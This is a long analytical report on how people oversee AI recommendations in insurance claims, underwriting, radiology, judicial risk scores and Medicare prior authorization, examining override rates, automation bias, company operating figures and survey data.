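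Fraud analysts at online retailers do work that resembles fraud referral in insurance. At one large merchant, software scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. It approves purchases below 500 (82.1% of the total), rejects those above 617 (3.2%), and sends most of the rest to analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reports an early test there. Analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the facts of the purchase. Adding the software's score made them faster and much less accurate. Adding an explanation of the score restored some of the lost accuracy.

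Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the test with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They lowered the share of fraudulent purchases from half to 15%, the real rate among reviewed purchases. Analysts could now pass a case to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and the researchers counted the money lost through mistakes instead of the number of mistakes. They also gave some analysts random or irrelevant explanations, to check whether any benefit came from the explanations' content. With 500 purchases in each condition, they found no evidence that explanations helped.

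The first test had only three analysts, so both results describe the habits of very few people. Still, the reversal is a reason for insurers to be careful about testing reviewers on a convenient batch of files. Reviewers who do well on a test in which half the files are fraudulent may do badly in their daily work if few of the files there are.

### An underwriting agent with a critic

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested a system that prepares decisions on whether to insure a business. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, reads the application, the inspection reports and the insurer's guidelines, then recommends accepting the business, declining it or referring it. A second agent, built on the same model and instructed to act as a sceptical colleague, checks every stated fact against the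 file, looks for breaches of the guidelines and lists its objections. The first agent revises its recommendation once. A human underwriter then accepts, changes or overrides the recommendation, and the system cannot issue a policy by itself.

In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no liquor, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first agent missed this and recommended the standard restaurant rate. The critic detected the contradiction, and the revised recommendation made the policy conditional on resolving it.

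The test used 500 cases from an existing collection of underwriting conversations: 100 simple, 250 of medium difficulty and 150 complex. Experienced underwriters had decided the right answer to each, and a senior reviewer had settled any disagreements.

| | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations, all cases | 92% | 96% |
| Correct recommendations, complex cases | 85% | 93% |
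| Cases with statements that had no basis in the file | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Bad risks that the system would have accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Contradictory files noticed, out of 30 in a separate test | 13 | 27 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The critic found 87% of the real problems, and about one in eight of its objections was unfounded. It made little difference in simple cases, where the first agent was already right 98% of the time.

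All of these figures measure the system's recommendations before a person reviews them. Roy and Singh score human underwriters at 100% because the underwriters' answers are used as the correct answers. The test therefore can't show whether underwriters decide better with the system than without it, or how many of its remaining mistakes they would catch. The paper lists the override rate as one of its measures but doesn't report it.

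That gap could cancel the critic's whole benefit. On 500 cases, the critic cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 40 to 20. Suppose underwriters would catch 60% of the mistakes when there are 40 of them, but only 20% when mistakes become rare and the files arrive with a second agent's approval. Then 16 mistakes get through in both cases. (The catch rates are invented, but nothing in the test rules them out.)

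Underwriters spent 5 to 10 minutes reviewing each recommendation, compared with two hours for a case done by hand. That is enough time to check the evidence the agent presents, but hardly enough to search the file for what it left out. In one case, both agents missed that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule, so the underwriter would have had to catch the error herself. Two agents built on one model are likely to miss some of the same things.

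Prepared cases are also tidier than real submissions, and these came with only one insurer's guidelines, so Roy and Singh call their results an upper bound on how well the system would perform in practice. They did not track which policies later lost money. They warn that underwriters may rely on the system too much, and they recommend regular audits that compare how often staff accept its recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

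### Five years of radiologists

Hospitals offer a much longer record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at a large academic health system. Software marks each scan as showing a clot or not. It moves the scans it flags to the top of the queue and adds an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area. The radiologist makes the diagnosis.

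Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's all-clears and 84% of its flags. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. Their disagreement with all-clears stayed at 2–3% throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell whether the drop from 30% to 12% happened because the radiologists learned which flags to trust or because they got used to deferring. Patients' death rates hardly changed, which rules out a disaster but not smaller harms. If the radiologists accepted a modest number of false alarms, and each led to unneeded blood thinners, the effect would barely show in the mortality of everyone scanned.

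Radiologists also varied widely around the average. After years of using the software, some still rejected half of its flags and others accepted nearly all of them. If claims reviewers vary as much, a claimant's chance of having a wrong recommendation overridden depends heavily on which reviewer gets the file, and a company-wide override rate won't show that variation.

### When overriding helps

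For US judges, risk scores predict whether a defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting new offences were no different from those in cases decided without the score. As with the Dutch doctors, following advice and being changed by it are different things, and judges may have agreed with many recommendations that they would have reached alone. (The review speaks of judges, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe the trial as an experiment with "a judge", so the 70% may be one person's habit.)

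Angelova and colleagues, whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, examined 62 judges to see what distinguished those who did better than the score. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how a defendant will behave. Both groups considered facts beyond the score, but only the better judges chose facts that improved their decisions.

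*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) covers child welfare call screeners whose system sometimes showed them a miscalculated risk score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the screeners passed on for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They could tell from other information about the family that something was wrong with the score.

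In the preliminary paper *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) evaluated a pilot at an inspections department where two algorithms predicted substantially better than the inspectors did. The inspectors used their authority to override the recommendations, but this did not improve their decisions on the department's other objectives.

Overriding AI advice very rarely can also be the right choice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, and recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Each time, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses.

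The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AI teammates to pick would have scored 77.6%, which suggests the teams were not just rubber-stamping the AI's answers. Teams that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one from the AI in 1.7% of cases, and teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from the AI in 3.9%.

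The teams made poor judgements mainly when they got false confirmation. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answer in more than 10% of cases. An insurer gives its staff the same kind of signal when it shows them a recommendation along with a second agent's approval.

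The players also trusted explanations that quoted the question or reused its words, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. A claims summary that quotes the policy heavily could be persuasive in the same way.

### What a single test misses

In an experiment that lasts an afternoon, people are using the software for the first time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people change as they keep using it. They define four effects that a trial should distinguish, which are easiest to see with invented figures for claims reviewers.

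| Reviewers' situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the software | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 86% |
| Have used it for a year | 82% |
| Used it for a year and have just lost it | 75% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the change in that gain with regular use, here a loss of 4 points. Their sum is the global effect, the 2-point gain an insurer gets in the long run. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the software with people who never had it. Here it is minus 5 points, meaning that reviewers have become worse at deciding alone.

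A one-day test would show the 6 points. Another common design switches the software on and off at random from one file to the next, for the same reviewers. If those reviewers have picked up the habits of regular users, the trial compares 82% with the software to 75% without it and shows a gain of 7 points. Most of that difference comes from the reviewers' lost skill, which the trial wrongly counts as a benefit of the software.

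Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns people to always have the software, never have it, start using it at staggered dates, or lose it at staggered dates. At any date, comparing new users with people who never had it gives the immediate effect, comparing long-standing users with new ones gives habituation, and comparing people who have just lost it with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. The design needs more people than a trial with only the first two groups to estimate the global effect with the same precision.

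Two of the design's assumptions would be hard to meet in a claims department. The software must stay the same throughout, but an insurer may want to update it. One person's exposure must also not affect another's decisions, but colleagues in a claims team talk. Assigning whole teams would solve the second problem but require many more staff. An insurer that introduces software office by office could carry out the first half of the design at little extra cost by choosing the order of the offices at random.

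### Vigilance and skill

Evidence is mixed on whether people become less watchful over time. The radiologists came to reject fewer flags. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a sentencing study in which recommendations came to influence judges less, and they take it as a reason to worry less about blind deference. However, judges must also weigh punishment and deterrence, which a risk score leaves out, so they have reasons to depart from the score that radiologists and claims reviewers lack.

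Bank managers who adjust commercial loan ratings do work that is closer to underwriting. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) found that they made most of their adjustments to loans in the middle of the risk range, and that they appeared to use less discretion over the years. The study does not establish whether the scorecard improved or the managers came to rely on it more.

Better software may make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those who worked with lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. This fits the model by Athey and colleagues, in which staff make less effort when the software is better.

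The radiology data include a rough measure of attention, which is how often a radiologist moved the cursor over the software's alerts. Radiologists who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who did so for 8% or 45% agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the software and the 45% group was examining it closely, even though both had the same override rate.

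Loss of skill is harder to observe because the radiologists and the bank managers kept their tools, so their records don't show how well they would now work without them. The Dutch study and the quiz tournaments both recorded a person's own answer before showing the software's. If reviewers did this on a small random share of their files every month, an insurer could track their unaided judgement without taking the software away. It would see any decline long before the software failed and reviewers had to work alone.

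### What carries over to claims

The people in these studies mostly had time to think. *The influence of applying insurance medicine guidelines for depression on disability assessments* reports that Dutch insurance physicians do about nine assessments a week, with two hours for each. Someone who has interviewed a claimant for an hour has her own view to defend, while a reviewer who closes dozens of files a day may not. The doctors' 42% override rate is therefore probably far higher than the rate in a busy claims department.

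The number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. That time includes waiting in the queue, so a radiologist could have spent half as long looking at each scan without changing the figure much. The steady figure is therefore weak evidence that radiologists read as carefully under the heavier load.

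Staff with different jobs at the same insurer may also behave differently. *The role of XAI in fraud detection of insurance claims* (2023) describes a process in which a claim handler passes a suspicious claim to a fraud investigator, who decides independently and has to collect legal evidence. Like the better judges and the child-welfare workers, the investigator has facts that the software did not have. A handler who approves a summary has much less information for deciding whether to override it.

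None of these experiments tested the effect of pay or production targets. The fraud analysts' employer measured their speed and accuracy, and it had a commercial reason to avoid both approving fraud and blocking legitimate purchases. Amarasinghe and colleagues count a wrongly blocked purchase as a loss, since the shop may lose the sale and the customer. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim, however, keeps the money, at least at first. If reviewers' targets follow the company's costs, they would have less reason to reverse a denial than the analysts had to release a purchase.

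Feedback is probably the largest difference. The quiz teams found out within moments who had been right, and over about two hours of play they cut their errors from 28% to 18%. When their AI teammates disagreed, they went from picking the right one 27% of the time to 75%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar point about laboratory studies of risk scores, where lay people predicted quite well if they learned the answer after every case and considerably worse if they didn't.

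Claims reviewers get slow and incomplete feedback. Suppose a reviewer upholds 1,000 denials recommended by software, of which 100 are wrong, and one in ten of the people wrongly denied appeals and wins. She learns of 10 mistakes, perhaps months later, so she thinks the software was right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Checking less carefully is a sensible response to the evidence she has. More experience won't correct her, because she never learns of the other 90 mistakes.

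Researchers who study judges face the same gap, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. They can partly fill it where courts assign cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and researchers can see what those defendants do next. Insurers could assign files at random too, but it would help them less because paying a claim doesn't reveal whether the insurer owed the money. Someone would still have to reread the file.

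## Operating figures from automated claims systems

Insurers publish figures on how quickly they pay claims, how many claims their software settles and what each claim costs to handle. These figures cover real claims, and far more of them than any experiment. However, companies choose which figures to publish, mostly in marketing articles and letters to shareholders, and a percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. An insurer that says it has automated half of its claims may mean half of all the claims it receives or half of those simple enough for software to attempt.

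### Allianz's food claims in Australia

Project Nemo, Allianz's system for processing spoiled-food claims, divides the work among seven agents. The tasks in this table come from Allianz, but the last column is an inference about what would happen if an agent got its task wrong.

| Agent | Task | Likely effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the workflow and receives the payout figure | The system skips or repeats a step |
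| Cyber | Oversees data security | Customer data leaks, though the decision may still be right |
| Coverage | Checks that the policy covers food spoiled in severe weather | A covered claim looks excluded, or the reverse |
| Weather | Looks for a weather event that matches the claim | An honest claim looks unsupported |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud | An honest claimant comes under suspicion |
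| Payout | Works out the amount | Allianz pays too much or too little |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarises it for a member of staff | The reader doesn't learn of another agent's mistake |

The coverage, weather, fraud and payout agents make judgements that a claims handler would otherwise make. The other three organise or check the process.

In November 2025, Allianz described AUD 500 as the threshold for these food claims. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, reports that customers ask for no more than that in 95% of cases. The threshold therefore excludes few food claims, but it also limits Allianz's results to some of the smallest and simplest claims a home insurer receives.

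Allianz has given two accounts of the time saved on food claims under AUD 500. In November, it said that claims that could previously take four days or more now took a day or a few hours, and put the reduction at 80%. In March, it said that processing had gone from around seven days to less than one, which is a cut of at least 86%. The accounts may differ because they cover different periods, as claims probably take longer after a major storm than in a quiet week.

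Most of the original delay was probably waiting time. Thomas Baach, a managing director at Allianz's technology company, said that food claims were slow because claims teams were concentrating on more complex losses from the same disaster. The wait can therefore fall by 80% without the work falling by as much. Suppose a handler used to spend 15 minutes on a claim that had waited four days, and now spends 10 minutes on it the same day. The customer's wait has fallen by more than three quarters, but the handler's work has fallen by only a third. The customer would see the same improvement if she spent 30 seconds on the claim, though she would hardly be reviewing it.

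Allianz publishes how long customers wait for a settlement, but not how long handlers spend on each claim. In its example, a claim reaches the final human review within five minutes. If claims still take hours to settle, most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for a person or for the payment to go through. Human review may now be the slowest step, in which case shortening it would be the obvious way to pay claims faster.

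Allianz is considering similar systems for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage assessments. A travel delay resembles a food claim, because an outside record can confirm what happened. Property damage takes more judgement about materials and repair costs, so the food results are weak evidence of how well AI agents would assess it.

### Whether Allianz changed who approves payments

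In November, Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." The trade article *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* also states that a human makes the final payout decision, but it relies on Allianz's account and isn't independent confirmation.

In March, Allianz instead emphasised that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and that employees are trained to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations. It didn't specify who approves payments. A person may still approve every payment, with likely refusals going to more experienced colleagues, or the software may now pay valid claims by itself and send only possible refusals to staff. The second practice would move Nemo from the third arrangement described earlier (software proposes and a person approves) to the fourth (software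 pays and a person handles every possible denial).

Allianz's process may have changed. In November, the company said that professionals always review and confirm outcomes. The March article defines human oversight more loosely, as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene. Allianz also wrote that potential rejections "are escalated", which would be an odd description if every claim already went to a person.

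However, the March article summarizes company-wide AI principles and gives Nemo only two paragraphs. It announces no change and says human oversight "remains decisive". A writer condensing the November account could easily have dropped the sentence about payments.

The wording changed, but these statements don't show whether the practice also changed. Allianz's payment records could settle this, because any food payment made without an employee's approval would mean Nemo was paying on its own.

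The answer matters most for underpayments. If only potential rejections reach staff, as in the fourth arrangement, nobody checks an underpayment unless the customer complains or Allianz treats a reduced payment as a potential rejection.

### Allianz's pet claims in Germany

In 2025, Allianz fully automated the decisions on 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims. This percentage appears to be of all those claims, not just the simple ones. Customers with simple claims received their money within a few hours of filing.

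In the automated system Allianz describes, the customer uploads a document such as an invoice, and text-recognition software extracts the details. AI models validate key fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, and compare them with the policy data. The system sends uncertain cases to a person.

That last step determines how the work is divided, so it matters which kind of uncertainty the system measures. Suppose a vet's invoice for a dog includes dental work, and the policy covers dental disease but not routine cleaning. The software may assign complete confidence to its reading of the date, price and policy number, but the difficult question is why the dog needed the work. The claim could go to a person only if the system estimates whether the treatment is covered, as well as how accurately it has read the invoice.

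The 49.7% is also a share of the number of claims, not of the money paid. If automated claims averaged €80 and the others €600 (both invented figures), the automated claims would account for only about 12% of the money paid. That percentage could be much higher if the automated claims were larger.

A single year's figure can't show whether decisions are moving from staff to software. Even if the automated share rose, the cause could be either better models or a lower confidence threshold for letting them act. According to Allianz, customers can always reach a person, and privacy notices explain when software may handle a case by itself. But contacting a person helps an underpaid customer only if she notices the error.

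### Lemonade from 2021 to 2026

Lemonade, a New York company, sells renters, home, pet and car insurance in the United States and Europe. Its claims bot, AI Jim, takes 96% of customers' first reports of a loss, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025 that it filed with the US securities regulator. In the same filing, Lemonade reports that it automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish.

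London Business School's *How Lemonade tore up the insurance rulebook* quotes an earlier figure of about a third. The article is undated but discusses the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, so it was written in 2020 or later. The costs and customer numbers below come from Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*, Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) and Lemonade's investor page.

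| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the bot handles from start to finish | About a third (2020 or later) | Roughly 55% (end of 2025) | All claims |
| Cost of handling a pet claim | $44 (2021) | $14 (2025) | Pet claims |
| Cost of handling claims | 7% (third quarter of 2025) | 5% (second quarter of 2026) | Gross earned premium |
| Customers | About 1.8 million (third quarter of 2022) | 3.0 million (end of 2025) | – |
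| Employees | – | 6% fewer at the end of 2025 than in the third quarter of 2022 | All employees, not only claims staff |

The automated share has risen, but part of the increase may come from a change in what Lemonade insures. Pet insurance became its largest line by premium within five years. Pet owners claim often, and Lemonade pays many standard pet claims almost instantly. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the bot has always settled 70% of pet claims and 15% of all others. If pet claims grew from 33% to 73% of the total, the overall automated share would rise from 33% to 55%, even though the bot had not taken over any new kind of decision. Separate figures for pet, home and car claims would show how much of the actual increase came from this change.

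The cost of a pet claim can be compared from year to year because it covers a single product. It has fallen by roughly a quarter every year, from $44 to $34, $25, $19 and then $14. The total reduction is 78% from the filing's higher starting figure of $65.

A lower average cost per claim can have more than one explanation. Suppose an automated claim costs $1 and a claim handled by staff costs $40. The average is $14 if software handles two thirds of claims. It is also $14 if software handles half and staff spend about a third less time on each of theirs, cutting the cost to $27. Staff decide more of the claims in the second case, but they may be checking them less carefully, or better software may have prepared the files for them.

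The ratio of claims-handling cost to premium falls when claims cost less to handle, but also when prices rise. Insurance Journal reports that Lemonade credited AI with nearly tripling its claims-handling efficiency and expected to halve its ratio from 7%. The ratio has since fallen to 5%. Premium per customer rose 7% in 2025, which would lower a 7% ratio to about 6.5% if handling costs per customer stayed the same. The actual fall was much larger, so higher premiums are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

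Lemonade also told shareholders that claims handling had gone from a variable expense to a nearly fixed one. If that is right, the company can take on many more claims without hiring many more people to decide them.

The headcount figures show a similar trend. Lemonade's customers per employee rose by nearly 80% between the third quarter of 2022 and the end of 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had more than 2.5 times the premium of four years earlier with fewer employees. But these employees include engineers and marketing staff, so the figures don't show how the number of claims staff changed. A company of 1,400 people could shrink by 6% by cutting its claims team from 500 to 300 and hiring 116 engineers, or by keeping its claims team and cutting 84 other jobs.

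Premium per employee is a poor measure of automation because it also depends on how much each customer pays. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Logs Q1 Net Loss With Topline Growth* (2026) reports that Lemonade had reached about $1 million of premium per employee and believed it was already roughly level with Progressive, Allstate, GEICO and Travelers, apparently on this measure. Lemonade's customers pay $414 a year on average, so $1 million of premium represents about 2,400 of them. An insurer whose customers pay $2,000 a year reaches the same figure with 500 customers per employee. Two companies can therefore have the same premium per employee while one has far fewer employees per claim.

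### Whether Lemonade's software may deny claims

In May 2021, Lemonade posted on Twitter that it analysed "non-verbal cues" in the videos customers record about their claims. Fortune (2021) reports that critics took this to mean the company was judging honesty from people's faces. Lemonade (2021) replied that it used facial recognition to flag claims submitted by the same person under different identities, and that human investigators reviewed those flags. It also said, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." Its stated reason was that AI is not deterministic and can be biased.

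The promise was narrower than it sounds. In a further explanation quoted by Mind Matters (2021), a site that covers AI, the company said it would let AI Jim reject a claim "based on rules". The annual report for 2025 is consistent with this, since it says the bot often pays or declines claims within seconds.

Lemonade's software may therefore deny claims, and it does. The company promised not to let AI decide to deny a claim, but fixed rules still can. That distinction has some value because a rule that refuses claims for thefts before the policy began is easy to state and check, and it treats everyone the same way. The distinction makes no difference to a customer who wants a person to look at her case before a refusal.

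The distinction also becomes unclear when a rule acts on information that AI has produced. Suppose a customer explains on video that her laptop disappeared the weekend after she moved, but a language model records the date as the weekend before. Her policy started on moving day, so a fixed rule denies the claim because of the language model's error. A promise about AI would protect this customer only if it covered the inputs to the rules as well as the rules.

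Software also influences the claims that Lemonade's staff decide. AI Jim assigns claims that it is not authorized to settle, and those that raise concerns, to employees according to their specialty, workload and schedule. When an employee opens a claim, an internal system called Blender displays instructions for the next steps, alerts about suspicious activity and, when possible, a determination of whether the policy covers the loss. Employees therefore decide at least some of the remaining 45% of claims with the software's help. If an employee accepts Blender's determination without checking it, the software has effectively decided the claim, even though the employee is formally the decision-maker.

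### Automated underwriting at Lemonade

Another bot, AI Maya, and software connections to other companies sell 98% of Lemonade's policies. This figure covers only policies sold, so it leaves out people whom the company refused or who found the quote too high. It also doesn't measure how much of the underwriting is automated. Lemonade says that Maya collects information, adjusts the coverage and creates quotes, while patterns found by machine learning inform the company's underwriting. People can still decide which risks the company wants and have the software apply those limits to each applicant.

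One of its systems does appear to refuse business directly. An internal bot called Cooper identifies wildfires from satellite images and blocks advertisements and sales in the affected areas. An insurer would probably want to stop selling policies near a fire even if a person made the decision. But if the software draws the area too widely, people who are wrongly excluded may never see an advertisement or apply, so there is no application for a person to review afterwards.

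Lemonade also bases its car insurance prices partly on whether a person or the car's software is driving. It uses data from Tesla cars to tell the two apart and charges half as much for miles driven by the software. If the system mistakes a software-driven mile for a human-driven one, the customer pays twice the correct price for that mile. Reviewing every mile would be impractical for people, who can more usefully decide on the pricing rule and how to test the data behind it.

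### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model brings AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington on January 1, 2026, and plans to continue it until the end of 2031. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes how the pilot works and what evidence should be required of it.

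WISeR covers selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. It excludes emergency care, services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and services where a substantial delay would be dangerous. A doctor can request approval in advance, or provide the service first and have it reviewed before Medicare pays.

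Private companies carry out the reviews using AI and their own clinical staff. CMS allows software to help process a request, but appropriately licensed clinicians must make any recommendation against payment. Bair warns that software can still become the "default gatekeeper" if it sorts requests, extracts the evidence and flags what seems to be missing, because reviewers may come to depend on what it shows them.

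The payment method adds to this concern because CMS pays the companies a percentage of the reduction in spending on wasteful or inappropriate care. CMS adjusts the payment based on refusals and successful appeals, how quickly and clearly the company explains its decisions, and patients' outcomes, such as signs that they still urgently need care.

To see how strong those adjustments would need to be, suppose two companies each review 1,000 requests for an $8,000 procedure, 150 of them for patients who don't need it. Each company earns 10% of whatever Medicare doesn't spend.

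| | Careful company | Aggressive company |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary procedures refused | 130 | 145 |
| Necessary procedures refused | 20 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 2 | 10 |
| **Payment before adjustments** | **$118,400** | **$188,000** |

In both cases, one in ten patients who are wrongly refused care appeals and wins, and the company earns nothing on those procedures. The aggressive company still makes $69,600 more, mainly by refusing care that patients needed. CMS would have to deduct $8,700 for each of the eight additional successful appeals to cancel that advantage through appeals alone. CMS intends to reward only reductions in inappropriate care, but a wrong refusal looks like a legitimate saving until someone identifies it as wrong.

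Bair's June 2026 commentary gives no counts of requests, refusals or appeals under the WISeR pilot. For scale, it cites a KFF analysis that found Medicare Advantage insurers, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. WISeR should be far smaller because it covers only six states and a short list of services.

Any refusal rate from the pilot will need to state whether it counts submissions or patients. Suppose doctors request approval for 1,000 patients and reviewers refuse 200, but 120 of those are approved after their doctors send missing documents. Reviewers have refused 200 of 1,120 submissions, or 18%, but only 80 of 1,000 patients, or 8%, end up without approval. The 18% is a better measure of the paperwork, while the 8% is a better measure of how many patients lose access. Requests made before treatment and reviews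 made afterward also need separate counts, because a refusal after treatment leaves the doctor unpaid for care already given.

Bair proposes that every refusal cite the Medicare rule behind it, the part of the rule the request didn't meet and any missing information. It would also state whether the problem was paperwork, medical necessity or a requirement to try another treatment first. These details could show whether a company was refusing care on medical grounds or mostly because of incomplete forms. They could also show whether it was requiring patients to try other treatments first without support in Medicare's rules or clinical guidelines. Bair also wants CMS to make each company disclose whether its AI only extracts documents, sorts requests or recommends decisions.

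### Wrong denials and claims that nobody pursues

An insurer's speed, cost and automated share can all improve while it wrongly denies more claims. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims and its software decides 55,000 of them, refusing 5,000. The automated share is 55% and the software is just as fast whether 250 or 2,500 of those refusals are wrong. If the average claim is worth $500, the additional 2,250 wrong refusals save the insurer about $1.1 million before any appeals. Handling costs may also fall, because a customer who accepts a refusal creates no further work.

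Investors often look at the loss ratio, which is the cost of claims as a share of premiums. Lemonade's fell from 73% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, and the company attributes its improving results to better pricing and selection of customers. That may well be correct, but wrongly refusing claims would also lower the ratio, so regulators and customers can't use it as evidence that the claims decisions were sound.

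Lemonade says it works to minimise its incentive to deny legitimate claims, partly through reinsurance, in which other insurers bear part of each claim. Its main proportional reinsurance covered about 55% of the business until the end of June 2025, and about 20% after that. Lemonade therefore now keeps roughly $80 of every $100 it wrongly refuses to pay, up from $45, leaving aside its other reinsurance and any changes in commission.

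The company also donates money to causes its customers choose, and hopes this will build trust and discourage fraud. The board decides whether to make the donation. In 2025 the company donated a little over $2.1 million, or about 0.2% of the premium it earned that year. A programme of that size can do little to offset what the company saves by refusing a claim.

Customers who abandon a claim are even harder to find than those who are wrongly refused. If a customer starts a claim but gives up because they can't upload the right document, the insurer may not count it as a claim. If 10,000 people with complicated losses gave up this way at the insurer described above, the total would fall from 100,000 claims to 90,000. The software would still settle 55,000, so the customers' difficulty with the process would raise the automated share from 55% to 61%.

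Other people never start a claim. A tenant may assume that her policy doesn't cover a stolen bicycle, or decide that a $100 payment isn't worth the trouble. Software that makes claiming easier can reduce this problem. An insurer may then receive more small claims and pay more people, but its denial rate may also rise because some of the new claims aren't covered.

In health care, Bair notes that few appeals doesn't necessarily mean the refusals were right. Patients may have received a different treatment, the reviewer may have reconsidered informally, or the appeal may have been too much work. Delayed payments can also reduce access without adding to the number of refusals. If a doctor's office waits unpredictably long for payment under WISeR, it may ask patients for deposits or stop offering the service, and nobody submits a request for a service that the office no longer offers. Bair recommends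 tracking how long payments take and whether practices cut back.

Outside examiners can fill part of this gap. The Illinois Department of Insurance examined Lemonade's home, car and pet business for compliance with state law, and its report lists violations with the sample examined and the percentage of errors. If the sample includes refused claims and small payments, the error rate can show how often claims are mishandled, which a company's automated share does not measure. An examination of claims files would still miss policyholders who had a loss but never filed a claim, and finding them would require a survey.

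## What surveys of insurers, adjusters and doctors report

Unlike the operating figures that insurers choose to publish, their answers to regulators' surveys respond to questions they didn't choose. The most detailed survey covers health insurance. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, analyses answers that 93 companies gave to 16 US states. The states sent out their questions in October 2024 and requested answers by January 2025. They agreed to keep each company's answers confidential and not to use them to judge whether it was obeying the law. This gave companies less reason to distort their answers, though the answers are still self-reported.

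### How many health insurers use AI

Of the 93 companies, 78 (84%) used AI somewhere in their health business. That figure includes marketing and data processing, so it is a poor measure of AI use in claims.

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) says that 56% of insurers in the same survey reported using AI for utilization management, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding whether and how much to pay) and 37% for prior authorization. However, these percentages match the counts in the survey report only if insurers that planned to start within a year are counted as users.

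| Area | In live use | In live use or planned within a year | In live use or planned at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization management | 42 (45%) | 52 (56%) | 60 (65%) |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 41 (44%) | 50 (54%) |
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 34 (37%) | 62 (67%) |

By this count, fewer than one in five insurers were using AI for prior authorization when they answered the survey. Many of the planned uses may have started since, so 37% could be roughly right for early 2026, but the survey isn't evidence of that.

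Even the lower figure is uncertain. Only 18 companies reported live use of AI for prior authorization overall, yet 29 that sell individual policies reported live use of AI to review requests for approval. Some may have counted their vendors' software in one answer but not the other. In the individual market, 28 insurers said their utilization management vendors had AI in live use.

### Approvals and denials

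The states asked insurers separately about using AI to review prior authorization requests for approval and for denial. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives the answers for each market. The last two columns count insurers that were using AI for that purpose, planning to, or only exploring it.

| Market | Insurers | AI to review for approval | AI to review for denial |
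|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employers | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employers | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Students | 18 | 14 | 2 |

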